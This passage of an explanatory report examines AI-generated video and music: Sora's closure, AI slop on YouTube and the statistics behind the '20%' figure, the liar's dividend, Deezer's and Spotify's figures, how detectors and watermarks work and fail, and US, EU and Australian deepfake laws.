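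Legal risk is harder to weigh. Sora's users copied characters from *SpongeBob* and *Dragon Ball Z* almost at once, and the Journal reported copyright trouble and worries inside OpenAI that low-quality clips would damage its brand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. But OpenAI's rivals faced similar risks and kept offering video generators. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2 in February 2026, and Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter within days. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards and carried on. The episode named Seedance 2 among the competitors that had eroded Sora's lead, and rankings and user numbers support this. When OpenAI announced the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on a leaderboard of text-to-video models, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Kling averaged 7.8 million monthly users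 in March 2026 and Sora 4.7 million, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026).

The change of strategy probably best explains the timing. OpenAI was short of processors, and before announcing the closure it reportedly moved those used for Sora to a new model for coding and business products. A clip that cost $1.30 also used processors that could have served customers who paid more.

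Sora may return through a start-up that would adapt the model for film-makers. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was in talks with the company. The start-up's founders are Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up, but the two sides had not agreed whether the start-up would get the model.

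### AI slop on YouTube

In the June video, Altraide turned from the companies that make video generators to the people who use them to earn advertising money. His description of the episode, reproduced in digifella's *YouTube's 20% AI Slop* (2026), is milder than its title. He wrote that YouTube was going through "a bit of a rough patch" with AI and "something is finally being done about it".

The examples in Summify's *YouTube is Already 20% AI Slop* include an Indian channel about a human-like monkey, videos about what ancient humans did all day, and a Pakistani channel that YouTube deleted for invented footage of catastrophic floods. Another channel allegedly took other people's videos and used AI to replace parts of the picture. The episode also described a routine in which producers transcribe a successful video, have a chatbot rewrite it as something else, such as a nursery rhyme, and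 feed the result to a video generator. Someone who has automated this can publish 30 videos a day. Altraide contrasted this approach with that of an AI artist who carefully storyboards his ideas before generating anything.

404 Media had already reported on the history videos, AI-made documentaries that mostly run more than three hours and that people play to fall asleep. One channel had streamed them around the clock for weeks. Historians who spend weeks or months on a script cannot match that output, and half-asleep listeners are unlikely to notice mistakes.

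The episode's earnings figures, which vary in quality, include people making more than $21,000 a month, a monkey channel making over $4 million a year, and about $117 million a year for makers of such videos. YouTube does not publish what channels earn, so the last two are outside estimates. Smaller sums are better documented. According to Search Engine Journal, Fortune examined the analytics and advertising payments of a network run by Adavia Davis, aged 22, and found income of about $40,000 to $60,000 a month from some 2 million views a day. That is 67 cents to a dollar per thousand views. Each video on his main history channel cost about $60 to make. A student named Garilao told Michigan Public (2025) that he made $9,000 in his best month, more than a year's pay in the entry-level job he expected after graduating. Where wages are that low, a channel can be worth running even if its audience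 is too small to support a professional studio.

Altraide mainly criticised YouTube for fighting slop while promoting AI tools that make more of it. One example was a feature for remixing other people's clips, which gave "horrific" results when a channel tried it. He also argued that YouTube rewards volume and quick engagement over careful work, and he complained about mistaken bans of human creators. His criticism of the incentives is stronger, because YouTube's new AI labels were not meant to affect recommendations or advertising income, so a labelled video can earn as much as before.

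#### Is YouTube 20% AI slop?

The figure in the title comes from a late 2025 study by Kapwing, which sells online video-editing software. Its researchers opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 videos in the account's feed of Shorts, YouTube's short vertical clips. AI-generated videos made up 104 of the 500, or 20.8%.

If those 500 videos had been a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be

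1.96 × √(0.208 × 0.792 / 500) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 17% to 24%. The formula assumes that each video is an independent draw from the same pool. A recommendation system doesn't work that way. It favours clips that have held other viewers' attention, and it adjusts to what the account has just watched, so one AI clip can lead to several more. Suppose the videos came in runs of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between videos in the same run. The margin would then grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, to nearly 7 points.

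The larger problem, even after that correction, is that Kapwing tested only one account. An account opened in a different country or a month later might have received 10% or 35%, and a single feed cannot show how much feeds differ. A new account's feed also doesn't measure YouTube as a whole. AI-made videos could make up very different shares of all uploads, of all the hours people watch and of the recommendations to established users. Measuring their share of uploads would take a random sample of uploads. The title would be accurate if it said that about a fifth of the Shorts in one new account's feed were AI-made.

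Kapwing's second figure, which has caused more confusion, is that 165 of the 500 videos, or 33%, were "brain rot", meaning videos that are compulsive to watch but have little content. People can make these without AI. Rude Vulture's *As Much As 20% Of YouTube Is Already Overtaken By AI Content* reports this correctly. eWeek's *AI Conquers YouTube* refers to "another 165" videos, as if they were in addition to the 104, and its headline presents the 33% as fake content. Summify's account of the episode also describes the 33% as AI-generated.

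The episode also cited a Guardian analysis in which almost 10% of the fastest-growing YouTube channels were AI-made. That is good evidence that slop can find an audience quickly, but weak evidence about the rest of the site, because fast-growing channels are an unusual group.

### Trust in video evidence

Altraide's two videos treated trust mainly as a problem of viewers being misled. In April he listed deepfakes and illegal content among the things that made Sora hard to moderate. In June he said that many people, especially older ones, did not realise they were watching AI-made videos full of false information, and he urged critical thinking. The summaries include no discussion of the opposite mistake, rejecting real footage as fake.

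Sam Gregory's argument in *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing* centers on that mistake. Gregory leads WITNESS, the human rights group that Full Fact consulted about the Traoré speech. He argues that realistic generated video harms evidence by letting people fabricate events and giving them an excuse to deny real ones. Legal scholars call the advantage that guilty people gain from this excuse the liar's dividend. One of his examples is a walkie-talkie recording in which military leaders seem to call for attacks on civilians. It may be authentic, but detection tools struggle with the language and format, so anyone it implicates can say it was made with AI.

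In a third of the cases WITNESS had recently worked on, someone had dismissed real content as AI-made. Other human rights groups have even asked WITNESS to confirm evidence of atrocities before anyone has disputed it. These cases involve disputed material that people brought to specialists, so the fraction does not apply to footage in general, but it does show that people regularly dismiss real content this way when the stakes are high.

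Gregory's argument depends partly on how well people can tell real video from fake. Farid told WBUR that people in his studies could no longer reliably distinguish fake still images or voices from real ones, and he expected the same to be true of video within a year. Runway, which sells a video generator, tested people's ability to identify generated video in *The Turing Reel* (2026). About a thousand people each watched 20 short clips, some real and some made by its Gen-4.5 model, and judged whether each was real. They were right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Roughly one in ten got at least 15 right, Runway's threshold for doing better than chance. Those high scorers may not be unusually skilled, because if everyone had the same 57% chance on each clip, about 8% would still reach 15. Runway also has a commercial interest in showing that its videos look realistic,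 and participants saw the clips without the captions, accounts and news reports that help people judge videos elsewhere.

Sceptics can point to the experiment in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), in which Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when the scandal was reported in text but did little when there was video, apparently because viewers still trusted what they could see. However, the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing clip by typing a sentence, so the result might be weaker today.

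Farid's remarks give another reason to doubt that realism is the main danger. Fake Sora videos about people misusing food stamps reached Fox News, which at first covered them as real. Farid thought such clips succeed because they fit what viewers already want to believe, and said they don't need to be very good. If he is right, better generators add less to deception than Gregory fears, and a simple edit like the altered photograph of Emma González can do similar damage. But a politician caught on camera can deny real footage more easily when the public knows that perfect fakes are possible, whether or not anyone has made one.

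OpenAI defended the early release of Sora 2 as a way to let society adapt and set norms before more powerful systems arrived, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument, which Farid called strange because the company had released the app first and added safeguards after seeing the damage. When Sora closed, Gregory told The Verge, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that in six months OpenAI had normalised uncertainty about everything from casual comedy to conflict footage from Iran. He said the consequences would "reverberate even if the app is gone".

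## Detection, labelling and law

Altraide's 2026 videos described how three companies were responding to synthetic media. Deezer, a French music streaming service, runs a detector, software that estimates whether AI made a file. Spotify had removed 75 million tracks. YouTube had begun to label AI-made videos automatically while promoting AI tools to uploaders. Several figures in the summaries of these videos differ from the companies' own.

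### Deezer's figures

According to Summify, the spring episode said that about 34% of the tracks uploaded to Spotify each day were AI-made. That figure is for Deezer, which said in a press release of 12 November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of daily deliveries (Deezer, 2025). The episode's other number, 60,000 tracks a day, is from January 2026, when the share was 39%, according to The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026). Spotify's share may be similar to Deezer's, since distributors often send the same song to several services.

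The AI share of uploads to Deezer has kept rising. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Deezer's figures imply that other uploads hardly changed, from about 97,000 a day in November 2025 to 95,000 in June 2026, so AI music seems to be adding to human work rather than replacing it. Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025.

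Summify gives the detector's accuracy as 98%. Deezer (2026) reports 99.8% and says the tool may miss two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks. Deezer's sales page, *Detect AI music*, puts the false positive rate, the share of human-made tracks wrongly marked as AI-made, below 0.01%. Deezer licenses the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in both numbers. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reports that Deezer's researchers have acknowledged that the tool recognises only the output of certain generators and that people can get around it.

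Even a tiny false positive rate can distort some statistics. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Suppose someone has 1,000 songs, all by human musicians, and the false positive rate is 0.01%. The chance that at least one song is wrongly flagged is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or almost 10%. Such errors probably make the 57% somewhat too high, but at that rate they could not explain most of it.

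Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and leaves them out of recommendations. It has also promised a switch, due by the end of 2026, that hides them from search results. The case for labels is partly based on a blind test in Deezer's 2025 survey, in which 9,000 people heard three songs, two of them AI-made, and 97% misclassified at least one. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of listeners did. Many probably mistook good AI songs for human ones.

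### What Spotify and YouTube did

Spotify removed more than 75 million tracks in a year, but it called them "spammy", not AI-made. The Daily Beast's *Spotify Announces Massive Crackdown on AI Generated Music* lists mass uploads, tricks to appear in searches and artificially short songs among the abuses that the company's new spam filter targets. People were doing all of these before AI could write a song. It is understandable that the removed tracks were taken to be AI-made, because a Spotify executive, Sam Duboff, mentioned "AI slop" and the 75 million together in remarks quoted by Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks*. He also said that Spotify receives around 100,000 songs a day, or 36.5 million a year. That is less than half the number removed, so the removals must have included many older tracks or spam that the daily figure leaves out.

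Spotify restricts some uses of AI but does not ban it. It allows imitations of a singer's voice only with that singer's permission, according to Uproxx's *Spotify Says They Removed A Whopping 75 Million ‘Spammy’ Songs*, and it promised to show in a song's credits how the artist had used AI. A reporter who reviewed dozens of tracks for 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* found no such disclosure.

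YouTube's automatic labels began in May 2026, as reported in the June episode. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* lists three triggers: the uploader used one of YouTube's AI tools, the file has a signed record of its origin, or YouTube's detector judges that AI made or altered it. Uploaders can usually correct a mistaken label, but they cannot remove one that comes from YouTube's tools or a signed record, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. YouTube can therefore promote its AI tools and label their output reliably, though labels do not make slop less profitable.

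Summify also reports that YouTube deleted "4.7 billion views worth of AI content" in May alone. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) attributes those views to 16 channels that YouTube had terminated. The total shows that YouTube removed some very large channels, but not how many smaller ones remained.

On 14 October YouTube extended its labels to songs made mainly with generative AI (Hutchinson, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, 2026). Two weeks later, a small website checked nine uploads by three acts that the music press had described as AI-made, including the Velvet Sundown, and found no label on any of them. Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) describes a weakness in this test: the testers had found no labelled song on which to try their method. YouTube was also still rolling out the labels.

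### How a detector works

Music detectors of one well-studied type look for traces of the generator's design. Many generators build a waveform by stretching a shorter internal sequence in several stages. A stage that stretches a sequence with f_s samples a second by a factor of k leaves faint tones at evenly spaced frequencies:

0, f_s, 2f_s, … up to k · f_s / 2

If f_s is 2,000 and k is 8, the tones are at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 kilohertz. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, explain that the positions depend on the network's architecture and not on the music in its training data. A melody moves around while these tones stay put, so the detector averages the spectrum over the whole track to get S(f), the strength of each frequency f. It then subtracts a smooth baseline, H(f), and keeps whatever sticks out:

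A(f) = max(S(f) − H(f), 0)

A simple classifier multiplies each of these peaks by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the peaks match those of a known generator. This method is more than 99% accurate on unaltered tracks from generators in its training data.

It works less well on a new generator because a different design puts the tones elsewhere. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, tested SpecTTTra, a publicly released detector of a different type that learns from whole spectrograms. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of AI songs found, and is 1 if both are perfect. SpecTTTra scored 0.965 on songs from version 3.5 of Suno but 0.360 on songs from version 5, which was not in its training data. About 79% of its flags on the newer songs were right, which, given the F1 score, means it found only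 about 23% of those songs. Retraining on songs from version 5 would probably fix much of this, but someone has to collect them first.

Editing a song can defeat a detector even when the detector was trained on songs from the same generator. Speeding up a song by 10% moves a tone from 8 kilohertz to 8.8, where the detector gives it no weight. When the researchers changed the speed of Suno v5 songs at random, between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, the F1 score of the simple peak detector fell from 0.998 to 0.008. They then put frequency on a logarithmic scale, where a change of speed shifts every peak by the same distance, and slid the learned pattern along the scale to find the best fit. After training on altered songs, the new detector scored 0.986. It was still weak on songs with altered pitch, and the researchers had not tested it on compressed files.

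Compression is a problem because formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds that people are unlikely to notice, including faint high tones. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) tested a detector on everyday alterations, including low-quality MP3 and two similar formats. They concluded that such models are generally not robust to changes they weren't designed to handle. Cutting the sampling rate does similar damage. In *The AI music arms race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) worked with 30,000 tracks and found that reducing the rate to 22,050 samples a second, which removes everything above about 11 kilohertz, reversed the verdict on many AI songs. One of the detectors they tested was a commercial product from Ircam Amplify. The company advertises 99% accuracy and less than 1% false positives, and may have improved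 the product since the test.

Detectors can also mistake edited human music for AI. For *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) collected AI versions of songs from YouTube, along with ordinary remixes, slowed copies and other edits of the same songs. They trained a detector on some songs and tested it on uploads of 15 others. It averaged 81% across the two classes on whole videos, but on ten-second clips it mistook 28% of the edited ones for AI. The detector was small and academic, and the researchers could not always tell whether an uploader had used AI for an edit. Still, YouTube has a lot of edited music, and a test that compares AI songs only with clean studio recordings will miss this problem.

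### False positives and mistaken bans

How far to trust a flag depends on how common AI-made work is among the files checked, as well as on the detector. If p is the share of uploads that are AI-made, s the share of those that the detector catches, and c the share of human-made uploads that it correctly clears, then the share of flags that are right is

s · p / [s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p)]

Suppose s and c are both 98%, the accuracy given in Summify's account. If 340 of 1,000 uploads are AI-made, the detector flags about 333 of them and 13 human tracks, so 96% of its flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-made, it flags all or nearly all of them and about 20 human tracks, so 33% of its flags are right. A detector that works well on new uploads can therefore be wrong about most of the tracks it flags in a catalogue of established musicians.

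Deezer receives roughly 95,000 tracks a day that it does not classify as AI. It would wrongly label about 1,900 human tracks a day at a false positive rate of 2%, and fewer than ten at the 0.01% rate given on its sales page. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false accusation can irreparably harm a musician's finances and reputation, and they want people to review a detector's scores before a company acts on them.

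Altraide's June episode described human creators whose channels YouTube had wrongly terminated. They included a stop-motion cookery channel and an animator who made his own 3D models, and some appealed for months, according to Summify. The details suggest several causes. An AI detector's false positives may be one, since even an accurate detector would produce many wrong flags if most of the channels YouTube checks belong to real people. But YouTube terminated the animator's channel for spam or scamming. It terminated another channel after a different user had uploaded copies of its videos, which looks more like a failure to establish who had published first. Applying an AI label and banning a channel are also separate decisions, and nobody outside YouTube knows how much the first influences the second.

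Constantin reports similar complaints from people who make videos without showing their faces, who say the campaign against slop penalises them. Altraide has some stake in this because slop producers also favour his off-camera format.

### Watermarks and signed records

A provenance label is a watermark or signed record that shows how a file was made. It involves less guesswork than a detector because the generator or camera supplies the information when the file is made.

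A watermark is a hidden pattern in the sound or picture itself. In a simple audio version, the generator adds to the music x a very quiet sequence w, made of +1s and −1s in an order that only the company knows:

y = x + a · w

To check a file, the company multiplies y by w, sample by sample, and adds up the results. The music's positive and negative contributions largely cancel out, while the watermark adds the same amount, a, for every sample. Ten seconds of CD-quality sound contain 441,000 samples, so a watermark a hundredth as strong as the music adds 4,410 to the total. The music typically adds or subtracts only about 660, so a watermark can be easy to detect even when it is too quiet to hear.

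A watermark shows that a file, or part of it, probably came from a generator that uses that mark. A file without one may still be synthetic, because many generators add no watermark and users of open models can switch it off. Changing the speed, adding noise or re-recording the sound through a microphone can misalign or mask the watermark's pattern, although sturdier designs survive some of these changes. Someone who learns the pattern could also discredit a real recording by adding the watermark to it. Suno and Udio both add inaudible watermarks, according to 404 Media, so Spotify could in theory use them to label many AI songs without a detector.

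A signed record is a note attached to the file. The main standard is C2PA, which technology and media companies jointly developed. The software that makes or edits a file records what it did, computes a short fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from that signer and that the contents have not changed since. This doesn't prove that the record is true, because a camera can validly sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake. A signed record is also much easier to lose than a watermark. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites and messaging services strip these records from uploads.

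Researchers have also tried to prevent copying. Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026) describes My Music My Choice, a tool that alters a recording in ways listeners cannot hear but that make voice-cloning software produce distorted noise. Its developers tested it on 150 tracks. Musicians have to apply it before release, so it cannot protect recordings already online, such as the ones Murphy Campbell's imitators copied.

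### Three laws

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish or threaten to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made fakes. The maximum prison sentence for publishing is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to look for identical copies. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake but shows it to nobody, or give victims a right to sue. It also has no procedure for contesting a removal, so critics fear people will use false requests to suppress lawful material.

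The EU AI Act is broader but mainly requires disclosure. Under Article 50, companies that provide generators must mark their output in a machine-readable form, and businesses and other professional users must disclose deepfakes. The law defines deepfakes to include convincing fakes of places and events as well as people. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a discreet notice. These rules began to apply in 2026 (Satish M, *AI Labels Everywhere*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, so that duty may not yet apply to all of them. Article 50 doesn't ban any deepfakes, and its disclosure duty doesn't cover people acting privately, who make many of the sexual ones.

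Australia's Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act, in force since September 2024, makes it a crime to send or post sexual material that shows, or appears to show, an adult who has not consented. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the offender also made the material. Other laws cover images of children. Like the US law, the Act does not criminalise making a fake without sharing it, though some Australian states do. It also has no system for removing images, which the eSafety Commissioner, a regulator, handles under an older law, the Online Safety Act. In September 2025 a court fined a man A$343,500 under that older law for posting fakes of Australian women on Mr. Deepfakes.

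There is no known record of Altraide endorsing any of these laws or a compulsory labelling scheme. Summify's account of the Campbell segment mentions an "urgent need for stronger legal and ethical frameworks", but it is unclear whether Altraide said this or the software added it. He welcomed YouTube's new measures in general terms, but the only other remedies traceable to him are critical thinking and data-removal services, both for individuals.
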